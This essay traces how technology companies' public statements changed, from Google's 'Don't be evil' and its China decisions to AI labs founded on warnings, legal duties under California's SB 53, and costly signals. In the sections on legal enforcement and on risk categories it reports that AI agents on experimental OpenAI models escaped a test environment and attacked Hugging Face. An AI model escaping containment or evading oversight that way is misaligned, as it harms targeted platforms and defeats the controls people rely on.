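# From "Don't be evil" to warnings about AI: how technology companies' public statements about themselves have changed

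## Kinds of company statement and what they commit a firm to

Large technology companies publish a great deal about their own purpose, values and effects on the world. What they say about themselves has changed since the late 1990s, most of all among frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models of their time. In 2004, Google told prospective shareholders in its *Founders' IPO Letter* that "Don't be evil" was an important part of its culture. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a misbehaving swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

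The two passages come from different firms, and Anthropic did not exist in 2004, so they do not by themselves show that the industry changed its mind. They are also different kinds of text. Google's letter was part of a share prospectus, and the founders urged readers to study the prospectus's section on risks, so Google was publishing warnings in 2004 too. This section describes the kinds of statement companies make and how far each one binds the company.

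### Eight kinds of statement

A slogan is a short phrase with no procedure for putting it into practice. A mission statement is a short official sentence on what the company exists to do, and a code of conduct sets rules for its employees. AI principles are a published list of what a company says it will and will not do with AI. In a safety framework, which is more technical, the company describes which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it tests for them, and what protections it will apply if it finds them. Executives also speak in their own names in essays and interviews, and testify before legislatures and courts. Risk factors are the dangers to its business that a listed company must describe to investors in official filings.

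| Kind | Main audience | Who can change it | What usually follows if the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan | Users, staff, the press | Founders or executives, at will | Embarrassment |
| Mission statement | Staff, recruits, investors | The board | Nothing, unless a regulator or charter ties the company to it |
| Code of conduct | Employees | The board | Discipline for the employee; little for outsiders |
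| AI principles | Users, staff, governments | Executives | Criticism |
| Safety framework | Governments, researchers, customers | The company | Criticism; in California, fines for the largest developers |
| Executive essay or interview | The public, policymakers | The executive, by writing another | Criticism; occasionally a lawsuit over a false fact |
| Testimony | Legislators, judges | The witness, by correcting the record | Prosecution for a knowing lie, nothing for a wrong forecast |
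| Risk factor | Investors | The company, which must keep it current | A lawsuit by investors if it misled them |

A lawsuit over a slogan would fail because it is unclear what counts as breaking it. Google's founders wrote that they would do good things for the world even if this meant forgoing some short-term gains, but they did not say how much they would forgo. In the same letter, they said that executives and directors would together hold 61.4 percent of the votes after the share sale. New shareholders who thought Google had broken its slogan could sell their shares, but had little hope of outvoting the executives and directors.

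Mission statements are mostly just as loose. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is an exception. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) benefits all of humanity. When it restructured as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware extracted concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, counts twenty. It regards as most important the requirement that the new corporation's directors consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. A committee of the nonprofit's board oversees those decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested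 a delay to a model. So the mission has had some practical force, although the public does not know which models the committee held up or why, and the campaigners found no sign that the committee has its own staff.

A code of conduct can have legal force, but mainly against the company's own employees. In 2013 a federal court in New York ordered a Morgan Stanley hedge-fund employee to repay $31 million in compensation for a period of insider trading, misconduct that the company's code had required the employee to report. Outsiders have had less success enforcing a code. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 over breaches of the company's standards, shareholders argued that its promotion of those standards had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, reasoning that such a code expresses aspirations. AI principles are in a similar position. A company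 can drop some of its principles without any outside body's agreement, even though they look like rules.

### Where the law takes hold

A company's statements bind it more tightly when they are addressed to investors. Rhode Island, which had invested its public employees' pension money in Google's parent company, Alphabet, sued. According to the complaint behind Justia's *Rhode Island v. Alphabet, Inc* (2021), Google and Alphabet hid a security problem, kept describing cybersecurity risks in generic terms, and told investors in filings that their risk factors had not materially changed. In the Ninth Circuit's *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), federal appeals judges let the claim over those filings go ahead, because a company can mislead investors by presenting a danger as hypothetical after it has come true. They did not revive the claims over the company's looser assurances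 about privacy and trust.

Google later agreed to pay $350 million to settle the investors' suit, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Google Investors Land $350 Million to Settle Data-Privacy Suit* (2024), though a settlement is not a finding of fraud. A consumer suit over the same core facts recovered $7.5 million, according to *Settlement of In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* by Robbins Geller, the investors' law firm. The investors received more than forty times as much, although it was users' data that the flaw had exposed, because securities law gave them a claim for losses on their shares and users had no comparable claim.

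Companies therefore have good reason to get risk factors right, but risk factors are not good evidence of what managers fear. Lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of, because leaving one out is more likely to bring a lawsuit than including it. Companies without listed shares don't have to file risk factors. OpenAI was still unlisted in September 2026, when it was reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner.

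Safety frameworks were voluntary until recently. California changed this for the largest developers with Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It covers companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. They may rewrite the framework, provided they publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds. (Whether a chief executive's personal essay counts as a statement by the company is not obvious from the wording.)

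Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a company just over the revenue threshold, one maximum fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Fines for multiple violations can add up, but the maximum for one is far below Google's $350 million.

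Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project interpreted OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as requiring special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives or sabotages, and alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that can also work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but conceded that it had no definitive test for this ability. A company that writes its own promise is also the first to interpret it, even when the promise is legally binding.

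A law that fines companies for breaking their own commitments also gives them a motive to promise less in the documents it enforces, and OpenAI appears to have done this. In May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework, written to satisfy Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Campaigners at Not For Private Gain compared it with OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which commits the company to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability in certain fields. They found no such commitment in the newer document, which is the one that exposes OpenAI to penalties. OpenAI did continue to apply the older framework, and paused some training and evaluation work when a forthcoming model came close to the critical level in cyber operations.

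Other laws reach further than the one written for AI. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That November, California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's assurances about secure test environments and robust monitoring misled customers and the public. It also cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, made over nearly a decade, which support the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable. If a court accepts these allegations, future plaintiffs will be able to use a company's warnings about a danger as proof that it knew of the danger.

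### Costly signals

Breaking a public commitment can harm a company even when no law enforces it. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes costly signals as pledges or actions whose maker suffers a political, reputational or financial loss after backing down. The paper is mainly about governments, but the idea also applies to companies.

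In his essay, for example, Amodei argued for pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Most of what he proposed depends on other companies and on governments, and requires little of Anthropic until they agree. Anthropic made one commitment on its own, which was to take in embedded evaluators. These are outside safety assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.

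The promise is evidence that a company is careful only if a careless company would not make it too. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth *B* to a company, and that letting evaluators in costs a careful company *c* and a careless one a larger amount *C*, because it has more to hide. The promise distinguishes the two only when *c* < *B* < *C*. If the reputation is worth more than *C*, careless companies will also sign up. The strength of the evidence also depends on the terms, such as whether evaluators can publish without permission and whether Anthropic could end the arrangement quietly. Amodei called on governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors, which would remove some of the disadvantage of going first. It would also make the step less of a signal, since complying with a requirement reveals nothing about a company's intentions.

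### New messages and new firms

An industry's message can change because existing firms say something new or because new firms say something different. It is easy to confuse these two causes when counting statements.

Take an invented industry of four firms, none of which warns about its products. Four newcomers join, and all of them warn. The share of firms that warn has risen from 0 to 50 percent, though no firm has changed its message. Now suppose that nobody joins and two of the original four begin to warn. The share again rises from 0 to 50 percent, entirely through changes of message. If no firm leaves the industry, a simple sum separates the two effects:

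change in overall share = change among the original firms + (newcomers as a fraction of all firms) × (share of newcomers that warn − share of original firms that now warn)

If four newcomers all warn and none of the original firms do, the rise is 0 + ½ × (100 − 0) = 50 points. If two of the four original firms start to warn and there are no newcomers, it is 50 + 0 = 50 points. If one of the four original firms and three of four newcomers warn, it is 25 + ½ × (75 − 25) = 50 points, so the change among the original firms and the arrival of newcomers each account for half of the rise.

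The causes probably differ too. An old firm that starts issuing warnings has presumably learned something or found a new reason to speak, while a new firm may only be expressing a worry its founders had before they started it. To tell these cases apart, anyone counting warnings or risk factors across a changing list of companies needs to follow the same firms over time.

### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

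"AI risk" covers at least three subjects that people often treat as one. Amodei listed them in a single sentence: AI systems that escape human control, people who use AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism, and economic upheaval. Executives discuss job loss more than any other part of that upheaval.

An AI system can cause job loss by doing what its maker advertised and its customer paid for, and the harm falls on the people whose work it replaces. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions and a model that helps them. In a loss of control, the system pursues something that neither its maker nor its user wanted, and they fail to stop it.

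Misuse, loss of control and job losses call for different remedies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) tied misuse to the safeguards that developers put in place and test, and loss of control to how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Neither set of measures would do much for workers who lose their jobs. In June 2026 Anthropic published one policy framework for regulating frontier AI and a separate one for job losses, as The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. California's legislators made a similar distinction in Senate Bill 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and evasion of human control.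 It leaves out unemployment, so an executive who exaggerates or plays down job losses faces no penalty under the bill.

An event can fit more than one category of risk. The attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack, which is the standard example of misuse, but it was also a loss of control because no human ordered it. California's lawyers dismissed talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blamed OpenAI for choosing to test models in a flawed environment when it knew they were dangerous. They accepted that the loss of control was real but considered it ordinary corporate negligence as well.

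The scale of a possible harm is separate from its cause. Catastrophic risk generally means the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of vital systems. Existential risk is the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a far lower threshold for catastrophic risk than either phrase suggests. The threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A company that reports a catastrophic risk under this law may therefore be describing something far short of extinction.

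## Early slogans and mission statements, 1998 to 2015

In the late 1990s, some of Google's first engineers feared that its new sales staff would let customers buy better places in the search results. "Don't be evil" began as a note to colleagues not to allow this. Within a few years, Google was using the phrase to describe the whole company.

### Who came up with "Don't be evil"

Marissa Mayer, an early Google executive who later ran Yahoo, credits the engineer Amit Patel with the slogan "Don't be evil." In her account, retold in The Week's *The stories behind 3 great business mantras*, she and Patel shared a cubicle in 1999, when engineers worried that sales staff would press them to move clients up the listings or build products they did not want. Patel wrote the slogan in tiny letters on the whiteboard of the room where the sales team met clients. Mayer later told the news site Recode,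 in an article that Low (2021) reposted as *Has Google's 'Don't Be Evil' Mantra Stood the Test of Time?*, that the visitors that day were from the Washington Post. She said Patel worried that Google might agree to put the articles the paper thought important at the top of the results. Google could not confirm the details of the meeting.

Other accounts credit Paul Buchheit, the engineer who created Gmail. In *Paul Buchheit*, a chapter in her book of interviews with company founders, Livingston (2008) places his suggestion at a meeting on company values in 2000, while the writer James Gleick dates it to 2001. Doug Edwards, who managed Google's brand at the time, told Ryssdal (2011), in *Google employee No. 59 on the search giant's early days*, that people at the meeting were drawing up a list of explicit rules and that Buchheit, as a programmer, saw no reason to write ten or twelve if one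 would do. Buchheit has said that he wanted something that would be hard to take out once it was in, and that the phrase was also a jab at competitors he thought were exploiting their users.

Mayer and Buchheit disagree mainly about the order of events. She remembers Buchheit quoting the phrase from Patel's whiteboard at the values meeting, whereas he remembers saying it there first and Patel then writing it around the building. But Buchheit shared an office with both of them, and he told Recode that Patel might have given him the idea. All of these accounts are memories recorded years later, and nobody has produced a document that settles the matter.

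"Don't be evil" at first had a fairly definite meaning, which was that Google would not sell places in search results, a practice among its rivals. Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy scholar at Berkeley, argued in 2009 that this original meaning had faded. The law required search engines to separate paid links from other results, so Google's practice was by then ordinary, and the company was left with a moral boast that people applied to everything else it did.

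### The founders' letter of 2004

Larry Page, who founded Google with Sergey Brin, explained the reasoning behind "Don't be evil" in a letter in the prospectus when the company sold shares to the public. He wrote that people trusted Google to help with medical and financial decisions, and that its results were unbiased because nobody could pay to change them. He argued that a company that behaved well would serve its shareholders better in the long run. But he thought that stock market pressure to meet quarterly targets often led companies to sacrifice larger gains later on.

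So Page asked investors to accept less voting power. The shares on sale carried one vote each, while the founders and other existing holders kept shares with ten. Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would together control 37.6 percent of the votes. Page compared this with the New York Times and the Washington Post, whose similar arrangements protected serious reporting when quarterly results were poor. He wrote that the company had "a responsibility to the world" and that the share structure would help ensure that Google met it.

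If good conduct is always profitable in the long run, a company needs only patience to follow "Don't be evil". Page did not discuss what Google would do if the right course lost money permanently, which is where a moral rule would differ from a sound business plan. Similarly, the voting structure protects the founders' control whether they resist pressure for profit or later change their minds. Page acknowledged that some investors might see the structure as a way for insiders to benefit at investors' expense, and that studies disagreed about whether such structures lowered share prices. Ten years later, Fortune (2014) observed that Google was still the founders' company, both formally and in practice.

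John Battelle (2004), a journalist and co-founder of the technology magazine *Wired*, wrote in *Now That The Other Shoe Has Dropped* that high-minded claims about reinventing business rarely come true and that making them is never in anyone's interest. The start-up investor Paul Graham, by contrast, came to think the motto might save Google from the laziness that had afflicted Microsoft and IBM, although he suspected that the founders found it constraining. He added that any company could adopt it, but he did not expect tobacco companies to try, because "people will hold you to it".

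### Deciding what was evil

An interviewer from Playboy (2004) asked the founders who decided what was evil, and reminded them of Schmidt's answer that evil was whatever Brin said it was. Page called this "not one of his best quotes". Brin's own explanation was similar. He said Google collected opinions, and sometimes somebody had to break a tie. Google accepted advertisements for wine but not for hard liquor, which he described as a personal preference, and it refused advertisements for guns. He said Google applied its ethics to advertising and kept them out of the search results. The interview appeared while the company was preparing its share sale, and Google added it to the prospectus.

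Employees used the phrase mostly to object to ideas inside the company. Schmidt told the American broadcaster NPR in 2013 that he had first thought it "the stupidest rule ever". He changed his mind after an engineer in a meeting called a planned advertising product evil and Google cancelled it. The journalist Steven Levy described something similar in his book *In the Plex*, quoted in *Celebrating Google's Don't Be Evil*: when an idea seemed anticompetitive, somebody would say that it sounded evil, and the idea would be dropped. Schmidt said in 2008 that the phrase was meant to provoke argument and was not an absolute moral position, according to a Reuters report that a moderator called engine (2008) posted to a webmasters' forum as *Google's Eric Schmidt Says, "We don't have an 'Evilmeter'"*.

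Google's *2005 Founders' Letter* gave outsiders a grander description of "Don't be evil", calling it "our moral compass" for making hard choices. An internal rule that lets any engineer stop a meeting can be useful, but the public cannot see when anyone invokes it or who wins the argument.

*In Search of the Real Google*, Ignatius's February 2006 article for *Time*, describes one decision that he saw the founders make. Four engineers proposed placing small advertisements beside image search results, which their trials suggested would bring in as much as $80 million a year. Brin said he did not see how the advertisements would improve users' experience, and the founders turned the idea down. The decision had a real cost, though a modest one for a company that had taken in about $6 billion the year before, and the founders knew that a journalist was in the room. Google introduced advertisements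 in image search in 2010.

### Google in China

China was a much harder test of the motto. The authorities had cut off access to Google in 2002, then restored it behind a national filter that sent people who searched for terms such as "falun gong" to blank or approved pages. In the 2004 interview, reprinted in Battelle's *Full Text of The Interview*, Brin said that Google had never agreed to conditions set by the Chinese government. He said that other search engines had opened local offices and in return offered "severely restricted information".

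Within weeks of the interview's publication, Google launched a Chinese news service that left out sites the government blocked, saying the links would not have worked anyway. In January 2006 it went further and opened google.cn, a search service based in China, where it removed forbidden results itself.

Google conceded that removing results from its Chinese site went against its mission, but argued that offering no usable service went against it more. By its own measurements, people in China could not reach its main site about a tenth of the time, and found it slow when they could. Google also promised to tell users of the Chinese site when results were missing, to keep the uncensored site available to anyone who could reach it, and not to store Gmail or blogging data in China, where the police could demand it. The last promise mattered because Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information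 that they used to convict a journalist, Shi Tao, who received a ten-year prison sentence in 2005.

Critics did not accept the comparison. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, called the launch a black day for free expression in China. At a congressional hearing that February, Tom Lantos, a Democratic congressman and Holocaust survivor, told executives from Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and Cisco that he did not understand how their leaders slept at night. Google was less accommodating in the United States, where early in 2006 it refused to give prosecutors data on people's internet use. Ignatius cited this refusal as an example of the motto at work. In *Google Don't Be Evil*, a contributor to an Australian mailing list recalled Schmidt's notorious defence of the Chinese service, in which he said that the company had drawn up an "evil scale" and found that censoring was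 better than staying away. If the recollection is accurate, Google had something like the evil meter whose existence Schmidt denied two years later. In June 2006 Brin admitted that Google had compromised its principles, though he still thought the compromise might give Chinese users more information.

In 2010 Google reversed its decision to censor search results in China. On January 12 its chief legal officer, David Drummond, announced that hackers operating from China had stolen some of the company's intellectual property, and that one of their main aims was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. He also cited growing attempts to limit free speech on the web. He wrote that Google would no longer censor its results, even if this meant closing google.cn. After two months of talks, Google began sending visitors to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. The Chinese government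 accused it of breaking a written promise to filter results. Human rights groups praised the move, while sceptics pointed out that Google had roughly a third of the Chinese search market and its local rival Baidu well over half, so Google had less to lose by leaving than it seemed. Google kept research and sales staff in the country.

The sceptics have a point about the cost, but China had more internet users than any other country, and Google gave up most of its chance to reach them through search. The two decisions are also less contradictory than they seem, because a company that weighs harms can reasonably change its answer after hackers break into its systems to spy on dissidents. The 2006 decision is hard to reconcile with what Brin said in 2004, when he presented local censorship as something other companies did. In an interview with Kuria (2017), *Paul Buchheit on Lessons Learned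 from Investing in 200+ Startups*, Buchheit, who came up with "Don't be evil", named the entry into China when asked about Google's mistakes. He then wondered whether leaving had been any better, since Google was now unavailable there, and asked, "Which is the greater evil?"

In August 2018, the news site The Intercept revealed that Google was building another censored search engine for China, called Dragonfly. Employees protested, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

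### Facebook and Microsoft

Personal letters from founders became standard in technology companies' share offerings after Google's. Quartz's *The Google founders' 2004 IPO letter has imitators even today* noted the trend when the craft marketplace Etsy published a letter of its own. Mark Zuckerberg wrote Facebook's in February 2012. He told investors that Facebook "was not originally created to be a company", but to make the world more open and connected. He said it made money to build better services, not the other way round. He expected people who could share more to hold their governments to account more effectively. Like Page, he asked investors to trust him, and he kept control of more than half of the votes.

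But the two companies were promising different things. Google's motto was a prohibition, and it at least implied that the company was capable of doing harm. Facebook's mission was a goal which the company advanced whenever more people joined and shared more. On that view growth was itself a social good, so an executive who wanted to know whether Facebook was doing good could look at the number of users. (The company dropped "open and connected" from its mission in 2017, after the political mood had changed.)

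"Move fast and break things" was advice to Facebook's programmers, and Zuckerberg mostly meant breaking software. He explained in the same letter that a team that never broke anything was probably not moving fast enough. In 2014 he replaced the slogan with "Move fast with stable infrastructure", because fixing bugs used up the time engineers had saved. By then outside developers and advertisers also depended on Facebook's systems staying up. The change had nothing to do with elections, privacy or mental health. Critics such as Jonathan Taplin, who used the old slogan as the title of a 2017 book, read it more broadly to mean that Facebook was breaking institutions.

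Microsoft, founded in 1975, is an example of how an earlier generation of technology companies described their aims. Its goal was "a computer on every desk and in every home", and staff sometimes added "running Microsoft software". This was a sales target with no moral content, and anyone could check it by counting computers. When Satya Nadella became chief executive in 2014, he complained that Microsoft had mistaken a temporary goal for a lasting mission, since it had largely met the goal in rich countries. In 2015 he gave the company a new mission, to empower every person and every organisation on the planet to achieve more. This is closer in tone to Zuckerberg's letter and, unlike the old target, has no clear point of completion.

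### Where the optimism came from

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two media theorists in London, described the outlook behind such statements before Google existed. In *The Californian Ideology* (1995), they argued that writers, engineers and entrepreneurs on the West Coast had joined the hippies' hope of liberation from authority with the free-market right's faith in enterprise, two traditions that should have been at odds. A belief that computer networks would deliver both held them together. On this view, a company can do good simply by selling its product, because technology frees people and markets spread technology, and governments need only stay out of the way.

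Barbrook and Cameron thought this was bad history. The American government had paid for much of the early work on computers and for the network that became the internet, and California's prosperity owed much to defence contracts. They also accused the ideology's believers of ignoring the state's poor, many of them black or Hispanic, who were unlikely to share in the digital future. They offered France as an alternative, where a public programme had put Minitel terminals into millions of homes in the 1980s. Louis Rossetto, the editor of *Wired*, one of their main targets, replied that they were clinging to discredited nineteenth-century economics and that heavy-handed governments were the reason Europe lagged behind. Minitel's later history did not help their case, since the open internet overtook it and France shut it down in 2012.

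Fred Turner, a historian at Stanford, supplied much of the detail in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). He distinguished the political activists of the 1960s, who marched and organised, from the people who left for communes and hoped to change society by changing minds. The second group liked small-scale tools and distrusted politics. Turner followed one of its central figures, Stewart Brand, from the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools for communes that first appeared in 1968, to an early online community called the WELL and then to the circle around *Wired*. Brand and his friends brought together people from the counterculture, research laboratories and business, who learned to describe the computer as a tool of personal freedom. Student protesters in the 1960s had treated it as a symbol of bureaucracy and war.

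Turner's argument is firmer than Barbrook and Cameron's sketch of a whole region's beliefs because it rests on a network of named people and what they published. But neither work shows that Patel or Buchheit got the motto from this tradition, and the accounts of its origin suggest they were thinking about a sales meeting. The history is more useful for explaining how the motto was received. By 2004 many people in technology found it plausible that a company selling advertisements could make the world a better place, so Page did not have to spend much of his letter persuading them.

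### Bill Joy's warning

The best-known dissent came from inside the industry. In April 2000, a month after dot-com shares peaked, *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, which made many of the computers that ran the early web.

Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics mainly because their products might be able to copy themselves. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large installations, and a bomb explodes only once, but an engineered germ or a tiny self-copying machine could start in a small laboratory and keep spreading. Knowledge alone might therefore be enough to cause mass destruction. He also thought computers might be a million times as powerful by about 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, which could make it possible to build robots as intelligent as people. Such robots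 might displace humanity, or people might come to depend on them too heavily to switch them off. Joy worried that his own work on software could be helping to bring this about.

Joy proposed "relinquishment", in which humanity would give up the most dangerous lines of research. He called for inspections like those used for weapons treaties and an oath for scientists similar to the one doctors take. This went well beyond slowing research down, since he wanted people to permanently stop seeking some kinds of knowledge.

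The essay drew wide press coverage. That same month, Joy debated it at Stanford with the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed him. Kurzweil accepted that the dangers were real, but argued that a broad ban would need a totalitarian state to enforce it and would drive the work underground. He preferred narrow limits combined with research on defences. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid wrote that Joy had predicted how technology would change without considering how society would change too. They pointed out that public resistance was already slowing the spread of genetically modified food.

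No large technology company took up relinquishment, and Sun went on making computers. Joy's essay shows that at least one senior person in the industry had thought about catastrophe, so its early optimism can't be explained by saying that nobody senior had. But Joy wrote in his own name, mostly about technologies that Sun did not sell, so the essay did not warn customers about Sun's products or give investors a reason to sell their shares.

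### What happened to the motto

In October 2015 Google became a subsidiary of a new parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's code of conduct told employees to "do the right thing", which it explained as following the law, acting honourably and treating each other with respect. This is narrower than Google's motto, "Don't be evil", and easier to apply. Several journalists noticed the change, including Roberts (2015) in *Alphabet drops Google's famous 'Don't Be Evil' motto*, but Google's own code kept the old motto.

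The more confusing edit came between April 21 and May 4, 2018, shortly before Google published its AI principles. An older version of its code of conduct, which survives as a court exhibit, opened with "Don't be evil" and Google's explanation that the phrase meant giving users unbiased access to information and the best products, and "much more than that". 9to5Google compared the two texts and showed that the company had rewritten this preface without the phrase. The closing line, which also contained the motto, stayed the same. Common Dreams (2018) reported that Google had dropped the motto, although the same article quoted that closing line.

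Google's code of conduct still contains "Don't be evil", although people often say that the company deleted it. The current version, last updated on January 17, 2024, ends with a request that employees remember the phrase and speak up about anything they think isn't right. Google did remove the explanation that connected the phrase with unbiased information and with users, so employees can't learn from the code what the phrase forbids.

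The surviving line may still have some legal weight, since the code binds Google's employees. In November 2021 three former employees sued Google, saying it had fired them for obeying the motto after they circulated a petition against working with the American border agency. Google said they had broken its rules on data security. The employees' lawyer argued that if the company could dismiss people for ignoring "don't be evil", the words had to mean something, and that a jury could decide what. The parties settled in 2022 on undisclosed terms, so no court ruled on the question.

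Mayer complained in 2008 that critics used "Don't be evil" against Google, and they still do. The phrase was never "an elected, ordained motto", she said in remarks quoted by Search Engine Roundtable in *Can Google Ever Become "Evil," Google's Mayer Discusses* (2008), but it was easy to point to whenever Google did something a person disliked. When a Google director resigned in June 2026 over the company's AI contracts with the Pentagon, the report by Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, appeared under a headline with a joke that Google could do "a little bit of evil".

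The founders also made narrower promises that are easier to check. In 2004 Page criticised web portals for putting their own content above other people's, and said that Google wanted to get users "to the right place as fast as possible". Google now puts an AI-written summary, the AI Overview, above the results of many searches, so people often don't need to visit another site. Playboy's *Google's Founders Said No Evil. 22 Years Later, What Happened?* (2026) cites figures showing that websites have lost about 30 percent of their traffic from Google since the summaries appeared, with losses ranging from 22 to 60 percent depending on the size of the site. The technology journalist Casey Newton told the magazine that Google had no real alternative once ChatGPT was public, and that the company would probably say it had found a better way to achieve the same goal of getting people their answer.

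## AI laboratories founded on warnings, 2010 to 2022

In 2000, Bill Joy argued that research into dangerous technologies should stop. Over the next two decades, people with similar fears about AI founded three companies to build it: DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. They thought that somebody would build it regardless, and that careful people should lead the work. It was unusual for a business to give the danger of its product as part of its reason for existing. The founders did not always tell the public as much as they told each other, and emails released in later litigation are often blunter than the announcements.

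### DeepMind and its ethics board

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, first mentioned DeepMind in public in August 2010, at a conference near San Francisco about machines overtaking human intelligence. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), he went to speak briefly with the investor Peter Thiel, who funded the conference and later supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million. Thiel worried mainly that such machines would take too long to arrive. DeepMind's mission was as hopeful as anything Google or Facebook wrote about themselves: to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

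Shane Legg, one of Hassabis's two co-founders, was much gloomier. He told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. DeepMind's mission statement left out these dangers, but Legg raised them with job applicants. Lila Ibrahim, who became the company's chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future.

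When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Neither company announced the agreement, which became public through a leak. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* answered the question of what such a board might mean with "No idea". Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, later told The Guardian that Google's offer had not been the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board. Tallinn had not seen the details of the negotiations, but if he was right, the founders gave up money for a safeguard, which is good evidence that their concern about AI was sincere.

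A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies had signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave the board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it ever built any. That would be a far stronger commitment than a list of principles, but outsiders could not check it. DeepMind would not name the board's members or describe what they discussed. In January 2016 Hassabis said that the board had met and that its purpose for the moment was to educate its members. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the quiet, arguing that a board meant for long-term questions should take its time. Another of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on the board, in which case they were partly supervising themselves. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had turned down DeepMind's request for more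 legal independence.

### Musk and Altman sound the alarm

Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, had invested in DeepMind before the sale. He said he did so to keep an eye on AI. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which explains how machines far cleverer than people could destroy humanity, and wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at MIT that building AI was like "summoning the demon". He called AI probably the biggest existential threat to humanity, and Nonprofit Quarterly (2015) recalled the remark when he helped to launch OpenAI the following year.

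He also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity, to pass on to researchers working on the problem. That was a large sum for such a small field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the budgets of two institutes that specialised in it at about $1 million a year each. Tesla was starting to sell driver-assistance software, but Musk had no AI laboratory at the time, so his warnings did little to promote anything he sold.

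Other technology leaders disagreed in public. On a visit to Germany in 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that machines would remain subservient "unless we really mess something up". When a New York Times journalist asked for a response, Musk wrote that any powerful technology was a double-edged sword and that this was why he and others had created OpenAI. In 2017, Zuckerberg called doomsday talk irresponsible, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

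In early 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that the machine would not need to be evil to be a threat. It might use up resources that people depend on while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. Altman admitted that he could not say whether such a machine was ten years away or a hundred, but he thought it sloppy to accept that it would be dangerous and then assume it would never arrive.

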